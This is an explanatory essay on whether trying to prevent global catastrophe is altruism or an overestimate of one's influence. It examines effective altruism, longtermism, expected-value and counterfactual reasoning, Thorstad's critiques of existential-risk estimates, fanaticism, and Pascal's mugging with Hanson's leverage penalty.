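# Preventing global catastrophe: altruism or an overestimate of one's own influence?

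## What is claimed and what the charge of arrogance says

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started it around 2010. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of its most vocal critics, explained the two words in the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). The "altruism" rests on the argument that, to be consistent, people who would make a sacrifice to save a child drowning in front of them should also give a good part of their spare income to help people far away. The "effective" part is the question of which charities should get the money. Early members mostly supported charities that fight poverty and disease or campaign for farmed animals.

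Some members later turned to preventing global catastrophes, events that severely damage humanity worldwide. Their main concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe is not always an existential one. Jim Holt, reviewing Ord's book *The Precipice* for The New York Review of Books in 2021, gives the example of nuclear war. The explosions and fires of a full-scale war might kill 250 million people, but Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at one in a thousand. His figure for all existential risks together is one in six, mostly from artificial intelligence with the wrong aims and from engineered pandemics.

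Many of these people are longtermists. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. One of its editors, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, is also a leading defender of a stronger view. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future, say from a century onwards, matter most. Another editor, the philosopher David Thorstad, doubts much of the case for putting existential risk first. But people who aren't longtermists can also want to prevent a pandemic that would kill a billion people now alive, and the charge of arrogance applies to anyone who thinks they can help.

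### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the concern with extinction goes back to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, ranks among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. On the last pages of his best-known book, *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. In 1984 that difference meant well over four billion deaths, while killing the last 1% meant fewer than fifty million more. Parfit nevertheless held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

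His reason was the length of the history that might follow. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, the part behind us would be less than half a second. Survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, but the greater one would leave nobody to do so. Parfit expected two quite different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the happiness lost. Others, who care little for that total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would count the achievements that never came.

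Opponents of the comparison include people who hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist are not worse off. They can regard the deaths in the war as terrible and still deny that the missing future adds to the loss. The comparison also concerns only how much is at stake in human survival, so a reader can accept it and still believe that nothing they do will make any difference. Parfit's later remark that we live at "the hinge of history" came closer to a claim about influence.

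### Expected value and counterfactual impact

Defenders of catastrophe prevention usually argue from expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving 500 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. Its expected value is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 0, or 5 lives. Although the project will almost certainly fail, by this measure it is better than one that is certain to save three people. Someone can take it on without believing that they will save anyone. A critic who calls them arrogant has to show that the 1% is too high, that the project was not theirs to undertake, or that something is wrong with their reasons.

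The figure of 5 lives may still overstate the person's contribution. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If another applicant would have taken the same job and given the project a 0.8% chance, the first person adds only 0.2 percentage points, which amounts to one life (0.002 × 500).

MacAskill made this way of thinking central to his advice on careers. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's critical review of his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, describes one of his examples. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but most of those people would have lived anyway, because someone else would have taken the post. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for forty years to a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria, at about $3,400 for each life saved,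 can expect to save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. MacAskill at first also argued that if one person turns down a banking job, someone else will take it and do the same harm. He and his colleagues later retreated from this argument, because there is good economic reason to think that an extra applicant raises the number of bankers. Even in an ordinary labour market with plenty of data, then, it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

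### Four claims in one sentence

"I can help prevent a catastrophe" sounds like one claim, but it contains at least four:

1. The outcome is still open.
2. Effort can shift it.
3. People can foresee the direction of the shift.
4. This person's effort adds something to what others do.

Each can be false while others are true. For all anyone knows, a nearby star might explode, but no effort would change the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill use asteroids as an example because they are a more hopeful case. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and was tracking more than 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide in orbits near the Earth's. If one of them were on a collision course, people could try to deflect it or store food for the dark years after the impact. More generally, Greaves and MacAskill look for cases where the world has not yet settled into one of several long-lasting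 conditions, such as survival or extinction, and where people can do something now to change the odds. The conditions must be long-lasting because most effects fade, and an effect that fades within decades cannot support an argument about the far future.

It is also hard to foresee whether an action will help or harm. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) gives the example of virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare defences against them, though a virus may escape from the laboratory or someone may steal it. In the earlier example, if the project that has a 1% chance of saving 500 people also has a 1% chance of killing 500 others, the expected value drops from 5 lives to zero. The person would still have an effect on the world, possibly a huge one, but would lack controllable influence, meaning they could not foresee the direction of that effect well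 enough to choose it. The Cardiff essay holds that harm may be as likely as benefit in work on AI or nuclear safety too. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Neither side has a long record of results to cite, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how much good a given sum spent on AI safety does.

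Only one of the four claims, the one about what one person adds, is about the individual. A large programme can shift an outcome in a known direction without any particular member mattering much. Greaves and MacAskill take what a whole society could do and scale it down in proportion. If $1 billion cuts the chance of an asteroid collision this century by 1 in 120,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by 1 in 12 billion. They think this division is approximately right. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, in which case a group could claim more for itself than its members could for themselves.

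### Is the individual the right place to start?

Srinivasan objects to counterfactual reasoning about careers and gifts that starts from one person and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. She finds it a small paradox that effective altruism has grown into a movement while remaining "profoundly individualistic", and she thinks its calculations assume that the rest of the world will carry on as before. She gives the example of an Oxford student whom MacAskill advised on whether to enter politics. MacAskill put the historical odds of such a student becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty, and the expected value of trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for someone who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Working it out would mean putting a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different society, and she doubts that anyone could do that.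 In Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, Torres similarly calls the idea of taking a well-paid job to give money away "very individualistic" and inattentive to the system around the giver.

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, develops the objection at greater length in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She argues that the movement owes its success mainly to its fit with the political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. Part of her case is that effective altruists assess single actions by their near-term results, because those are what their tools can measure, and so undervalue coordinated efforts to change institutions. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities. Of eight recommended organisations that dealt with farmed animals in 2019, six worked mainly for better conditions inside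 industrial farming, and only two focused more on replacing it.

Effective altruists answer that their method does not rule out collective action. They say it can evaluate anything with consequences, including a social movement, and can use the tools of history and political theory where trials cannot help. Crary thinks this reply fails because people recognise injustice from within particular social situations and relationships. In her view, someone who tries to judge the world from no standpoint at all will miss injustice, even with the tools of history and political theory.

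Her deeper objection depends on a contested view of moral knowledge, and readers who do not share that view are left with her point about measurement. This point applies better to bed nets and farm animals than to catastrophe prevention. Nobody chooses AI safety because its short-term results are easy to measure. The objection to individualism also doesn't show that people overrate their influence. Someone who assumes that everyone else will carry on as usual could just as easily underrate what they might achieve by organising with others.

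### Three charges of arrogance

A critic who calls it arrogant to try to prevent global catastrophe may mean that the person trying overestimates their influence. For example, the person may think their chance of success is 1% when it is one in a million, which would reduce the expected number of lives saved from 5 to 0.0005. This is a factual charge, so evidence about forecasting, history and how much influence varies between individuals is relevant to it. Thorstad's criticisms are largely of this kind.

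Or the critic may mean that the person acts for everyone without authority. Cardiff University's essay describes two friends roped together in mist on a Scottish mountain. Neither cares more than the other about reaching the summit or avoiding injury, but the one in front likes risk and the other hates it. It seems wrong for the leader to press on for both of them, and knowing the path better would not settle the matter. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) makes the political version of the charge, arguing that longtermist organisations, like other rich foundations, can decide what counts as good and shape public life with hardly any accountability to the public.

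The remaining charge is that self-importance is passing as altruism. Srinivasan notes how popular effective altruism is in Silicon Valley and asks, "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" Crary says that longtermism invites wealthy donors to see themselves as world saviours, singled out for the role by their success in business.

A person can be guilty of one of these and innocent of the others. A retired teacher who writes to legislators about pandemic preparedness may greatly overestimate the effect of her letters, but she doesn't make decisions for anyone else and may not want credit. A billionaire who cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be right about the effect and free of vanity, but would still have no right to decide for everybody. A health minister might stockpile vaccines out of a desire for fame,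 but with a legal mandate and sound figures.

The charge that people overestimate their influence is also in tension with the charge that they act without authority, because people with no effect on the world's fate cannot impose anything on it. When Crary objects to the unmerited sway of longtermist money, she grants that the money has some sway. A critic can make both charges consistently, but only by specifying who has influence and what kind. Perhaps the movement has influence but its ordinary members do not, or perhaps its leaders can change the future but cannot choose how.

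Good motives do not show that an estimate of one's own influence is correct. Crary accepts that many longtermists are sincere but replies that sincerity is no defence of the movement. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future and might have tried to do it by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. These people would have cared about later generations but been badly wrong about what would help them. A vain person's estimate, on the other hand, may be correct. Motives are still a reason to check, since people who would like their work to be momentous are more likely to accept a flattering number when the evidence is thin. Experience will rarely correct their estimates, because a project will nearly always save nobody whether its true chance of success is 1% or one in a million.

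## Theory: a small chance of success multiplied by a vast future

The expected-value argument for preventing existential catastrophe depends mainly on how many people might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of existential risk, estimated that there could be 10⁵² more human lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros), each a hundred years long, if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains on computers. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. From this he concluded that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

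Bostrom's figure is a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, but 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so he is too low by a factor of ten billion. In the forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to reproduce the result and could not make sense of it. Bostrom's conclusion is the same either way, because with a future this large, few corrections to the other numbers would change which option comes out best.

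Someone who accepts this argument can still think their own work will probably change nothing. But they need to believe that the work makes a catastrophe less likely, and that the reduction isn't so small that it cancels out the size of the future.

### The asteroid estimate

Greaves and MacAskill use smaller numbers than Bostrom. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, and they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The smallest figure corresponds to ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious computers. The main estimate is much higher because it includes unlikely futures with huge populations. If biological humans filled the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶ of them, so even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10³² to the expected number.

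Their best-evidenced example is the Spaceguard Survey of asteroids. The inputs come from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* The chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumes that such an impact has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would avert 5% of that danger. The survey therefore reduced the risk of extinction by

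(1 ÷ 1,500,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in three billion. At a cost of $71 million, this comes to roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100. Multiplied by 10²⁴ future beings, it is 500 million lives per $100. With 10¹⁴ it is only 0.05 lives, but that is still twice what $100 achieves when a charity spends it on bed nets, at about $4,000 per life.

Greaves and MacAskill do similar sums for other projects. The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100.

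| Project | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Several of these results depend heavily on the inputs. Newberry puts the total cost of asteroid detection to date at around $600 million. With that figure and the smallest estimate of the future's size, each life saved costs about $18,000, which makes bed nets more cost-effective. More importantly for decisions made now, most of the work on large asteroids is finished. The remaining risk of a 10 km impact this century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the last such asteroids could cost another $1.2 billion, so $100 now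 achieves well under a thousandth of what it did on average before 2012. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive version is true.

It is also easy to leave out a step. For the same remaining asteroids and the smallest future, Newberry arrives at just under $1,800 per life, while the table implies more than $3 million, because Newberry's calculation at this point omits the 1% chance that an impact kills everyone and the 5% chance of averting it. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses an older estimate by Jason Matheny, in which a $20 billion deflection system halves a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century. With 10¹⁴ future people, that saves 50 million lives at $400 each. If the risk is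 1 in 150 million instead, the cost rises to $60,000 per life.

Asteroid detection can be worth paying for even without counting these future people. Newberry considers asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, which would hit about once every 500,000 years and might kill 1.9 billion people. If warning averts 5% of those deaths, the $600 million spent on detection saved about 19,000 lives in expectation, at $31,600 each. That is less cost-effective than bed nets but far more cost-effective than much government spending on safety, since governments often value a life at around $9 million.

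The figures for AI safety are the highest in the table and rest on the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. If both figures were 0.001% and the future held only 10¹⁴ beings, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets would. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to hold all three beliefs, but admit that this is contentious.

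### The exchange between Matthews and Alexander

In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, August 2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews described an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the risk from AI. When he raised doubts, people often responded that even a tiny increase in the odds that 10⁵² future people exist would save far more lives than fighting poverty ever could. Matthews replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything". The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes the passage containing his reply.

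Matthews's main complaint was that people make up the probabilities. Perhaps a gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that works on AI risk, reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, that would save 10³⁵ of them in expectation. Or perhaps it reduces the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁶, in which case it saves far less than one life. The argument only works if somebody understands the risk well enough to tell which, and Matthews didn't believe that anyone did.

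The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), that the answer is probably not 10⁻⁶⁶, because nothing ever has so small a probability. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air (a chance of 10⁻¹² in any given second). A meteorite hits him (10⁻¹⁶), and he lands on a building that terrorists blow up at that moment (10⁻¹⁵). A newspaper blows across his face and reports that the presidential election was between Trump and Sanders (10⁻⁴) and ended in a tie (10⁻²). It also reports that he has won the Powerball lottery, which he had won the week before as well (10⁻¹⁶ for both). Multiplying these probabilities means adding the exponents, and 12 + 16 + 15 + 4 + 2 + 16 is 65. Anyone who gives the donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working thinks that this story is ten times more likely.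 (Matthews put the expected benefit at 10⁻¹³ lives, which implies that he meant 10⁻⁶⁵ and that the two are equally likely. A factor of ten hardly matters here.)

Alexander had a second reply for anyone who still preferred the tiny number. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid impact quite precisely, and it is vastly greater than 10⁻⁶⁶. Someone who dismissed AI charities by adding zeros to the probability would still face the same argument about asteroids. But Alexander agreed that this kind of reasoning, often called Pascal's mugging, is philosophically shaky, and said that the AI risk movement rarely uses it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to existential risk charities, a limit he admitted he couldn't justify. Other members of the movement wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that effective altruists needed to take Matthews's criticisms seriously.

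Alexander is right that some numbers are too small to be believable, and that people who aren't used to numbers of this size can easily write one down without noticing. His point is enough to win the argument if 10⁵² lives are at stake, because even a 10⁻³⁰ reduction in risk would save 10²² lives. It helps much less if the future is smaller. With 10¹⁴ future people, a $1,000 gift has to reduce the risk by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to do as much good as the same gift spent on bed nets. A reduction of 10⁻¹³ would save ten lives, and a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ would save a thousandth of one. Neither figure is absurd, and a comparison with tornadoes can't show which is right.

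Alexander also treats the number as the probability that the gift averts a catastrophe, and leaves out the chance that it helps cause one. If the two chances are close, the donation's net effect can be extremely small, or negative, even without a chain of coincidences. Someone who accepts Alexander's point about zeros still has to argue separately that the work is more likely to help than to harm.

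### Thorstad's three corrections

Thorstad's criticism is harder to dismiss because he accepts, for the sake of argument, most of what longtermists believe about value, including that more happy people make the world better and that we should maximise expected value. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he argues that the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are still many orders of magnitude too high, because longtermists confuse cumulative risk with risk per period, ignore background risk and overlook how populations change.

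Bostrom has a "conservative" scenario in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the cumulative risk of extinction (the chance that it happens at any point in the billion years) by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, should save a hundred million of those lives. The same isn't true of the risk in a single century, because humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row for all those people to live. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of that is (1 − r) to the power of ten million, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if r is below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is one in six, nearly 100,000 times higher.

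A small reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people who aren't born yet would have to make most of it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. A generation that runs a one-in-ten risk uses up as much risk as 100,000 generations that each run a one-in-a-million risk. Ord thinks this part of the paper is very good, and in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of it he mentions one remedy, a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a share of a fixed risk budget. A donor today might help to start something like such a constitution, but could not make later generations keep to it.

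**Background risk.** People who survive one danger may soon die from another. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. They assumed that if humanity avoided such a pandemic, its population would stay at ten billion for a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Even with a total risk of 1% per century, it is still $1,800 to $5,000. The best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

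Most estimates of the number of future people start from how many the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers start from how many children people are likely to have. Worldwide fertility has fallen from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and demographers mostly expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, compared with MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ for a future on Earth.

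Ord replies that the number of people a place can support is a better rough guide to future population than today's growth trends extrapolated for millions of years. This seems fair, since a population that stays below replacement for ever will die out, and few people would confidently predict extinction from current birth rates. But slower growth matters even in very optimistic scenarios. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, preventing extinction beats global health work if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

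### Why a dangerous future makes safety worth less

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, which he takes from Ord, to show how much depends on later risk. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

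Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Those who survive get this century, worth v, plus the future that follows it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth only one century. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also means that the people we save will probably not last long. In this model, a high risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for preventing catastrophe, although many people argue that it does. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, a high risk even weakens the case. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

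Thorstad changes the model in several ways that make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, then with a 20% risk per century, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5v. Even if the risk in every century could be cut by 10%, with value held constant, the gain would be only 0.56v, and a 90% cut would gain 45v. These benefits are large, but far smaller than 10³⁰ lives.

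The work may still be worth doing, because v is itself very large. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the gain is 0.00001 × v/0.2, or 0.00005v. If a century contains ten billion lives, that equals 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, about half the cost of saving a life with bed nets. But if the same money removes only a tenth as much risk, bed nets are better. Without the astronomical future, the comparison depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

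### The time of perils

The value rises again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r this century and then drops to a much lower level, q, in every later century. The people who survive this century can now expect a future worth v/q, counting this century, and the gain becomes

f × r × v/q.

With r = 20%, q = 0.01% and f = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.2 × v/0.0001, or 1,000v. In the simple model, halving the same 20% risk was worth 0.5v.

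The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is going through a short period of high risk. The name comes from a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many worlds, intelligent creatures discover science and soon have the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on their actions and survive, while others perish. Parfit's "hinge of history" is a related idea.

For the hypothesis to support astronomical values, the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards must be extremely low. If the later risk is 1% per century instead of 0.01%, the gain in the example is 10v, not 1,000v. The length of the dangerous period matters just as much, because if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the rest of that period. With a later risk of 0.01%, halving the 20% risk in the first century is worth about 135v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries,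 about 15v if it lasts twenty, and back to roughly 0.5v if it lasts fifty.

One possible reason for the risk to fall so far, so soon is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as in a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the model's result depends mostly on two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast. In the 2022 version of his argument, Thorstad concludes that the reasons for believing in a time of perils are too weak unless they appeal to AI. People who appeal to AI think that a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved system could protect humanity from almost every other danger. This is possible, but it requires the technology many longtermists fear most to keep everyone safe for millions of years.

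### How much does uncertainty restore?

Ord replies to Thorstad that Bostrom's argument requires only a small chance that existential risk falls to a very low level, and that the donor doesn't have to be the one who lowers it. He points out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years, so extinction risks of around one in a billion per year do occur in nature. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, that chance alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected lifespan, more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

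*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* puts the same reply in numbers. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that people saved from one catastrophe would get there before another killed them. Together, these odds divide the value of preventing the catastrophe by 100, which hardly matters if the starting point is 10⁵² lives.

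Suppose, in the earlier example, that someone gives a 1% chance to the time of perils, where the gain is 1,000v, and a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20%, where the gain is 0.5v. The expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000v + 0.99 × 0.5v, or about 10.5v, which is about twenty times what the simple model gives. So a person who thinks Thorstad is almost certainly right about the future should still value safety much more than his simple model implies. To avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting low risk is extremely unlikely, and his arguments don't establish that.

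But this reply restores the value only in proportion to the probability one assigns to lasting safety. Ord suggests that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough for Bostrom's calculation. In the scenario with 10¹⁶ future lives, that would cut the value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction in this century's risk from a hundred million lives to a hundred. Getting back to astronomical numbers requires a higher chance or a much larger future. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* also objects that the argument, which began with dangerous technology and a great many future people, now needs a technology that can reduce all other risks to nearly zero. The commenter expects this to put off many donors, as well as anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

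Another doubt is how long the effects of our actions last. The post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that where researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, as in global health, they fade to nothing over time, and that we should expect the same from attempts to reduce extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill would answer that extinction is different because it is permanent. That is true, but humanity could survive one threat and still die out later, and the effects of an action that only postpones extinction by a few centuries do fade. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the model of Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski so that the persistence of an effect can vary, along with the pattern of risk and the growth of value.

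### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Even someone who accepts all these numbers might refuse to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill ask us to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people we could have saved will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways in which their argument could fail. Ord makes a similar concession to Thorstad. He thinks the estimates of the future's length may be about right as averages, but that much of the average comes from a few extreme possibilities. He suggests that a better critique would ask whether we should compare such prospects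 by their averages.

Rejecting fanaticism also leads to problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. At each step the chance of winning falls very slightly and the prize becomes much bigger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after enough of them we have traded the certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. To avoid that trade, we could refuse one of the steps, for example by preferring a 50% chance of saving a thousand people to a 49.9% chance of saving any number at all. Otherwise we have to give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Neither option is attractive, and Greaves and MacAskill say that research on theories that avoid fanaticism is still at an early stage.

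Greaves and MacAskill also point out that the probabilities may not be tiny for a whole society. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Wearing a cycling helmet is not considered fanatical, although the risk is only about one in a million over 35 miles. But a single donor who gives $10,000 adds only a one-in-ten-billion chance, about a tenth of the amount by which a seat belt improves a driver's chance of surviving a one-mile trip. Greaves and MacAskill find the individual case less clear, though they are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities. A donor who trusts both could support a $1 billion public programme and still give their own $10,000 to bed nets, even though 100,000 such gifts would fund the programme.

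## Theory: how unlikely it is to be unusually influential

People who are reluctant to act on a tiny probability often suspect that it should be even smaller. Hardly anyone who ever lives can be in a position to decide the fate of 10²⁴ others, so anyone who seems to be in that position has reason to wonder whether they are mistaken. Their doubt is about the prior probability of being so influential, which is the probability they should assign before considering evidence about a specific project.

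### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the puzzle that started much of this debate in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high. The stranger's number, with one more arrow, is far larger.

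The stranger is almost certainly lying. But one common way of setting prior probabilities makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a fourth arrow barely lengthens the description. The number of lives can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and someone who maximises expected value has to pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

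Bostrom published a version in 2009 in which the mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days of happy life for his wallet. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continued the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's number is too small to cause the problem, because he readily puts the chance of a random stranger having such powers below one in 10¹⁸. He also regrets that people now use the phrase for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even when the probability isn't low.

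### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way out, which Yudkowsky worked through in *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013). If one person decides the fate of N others, then most people must be among the N and very few can be the one who decides. Suppose the proportion is one in N. Someone who knows nothing else about themselves should then give a probability of 1/N to being that person, and the number of lives they can expect to affect is

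(1/N) × N = 1,

however large N is. A mugger who offers to save a million people gets a prior of one in a million. If he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), he gets one in a googolplex, so he gains nothing by raising the offer.

The mugger can still strengthen his case by providing evidence. If the evidence is L times as likely when his claim is true as when it is false, the probability that it is true rises from 1/N to about L/N, as long as L is much smaller than N, and the expected number of lives saved rises to about L. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to prove his powers. If this sight is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest, paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, whether he promised to save a googolplex or vastly more.

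The leverage penalty would also change the calculations for existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for lives saved per $100 rise by a factor of ten billion when the expected future grows from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ beings. Under the penalty, the prior chance of having that much influence falls by the same factor. A donor would then need stronger evidence that the project works, and couldn't make up for weak evidence by assuming a larger future.

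Yudkowsky objects that a strict penalty can force people to reject evidence that ought to convince anyone. To believe a claim with a prior of one in a googolplex, a person would need more evidence than a human brain can take in. They would have to keep insisting that the mugger is lying while the sky burns above them, even if they pay him anyway because of the expected value. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent all those lives by blowing themselves up, so if the equations are right, we have enormous leverage. A colleague who applies the penalty strictly therefore tells her that the equations must be wrong.

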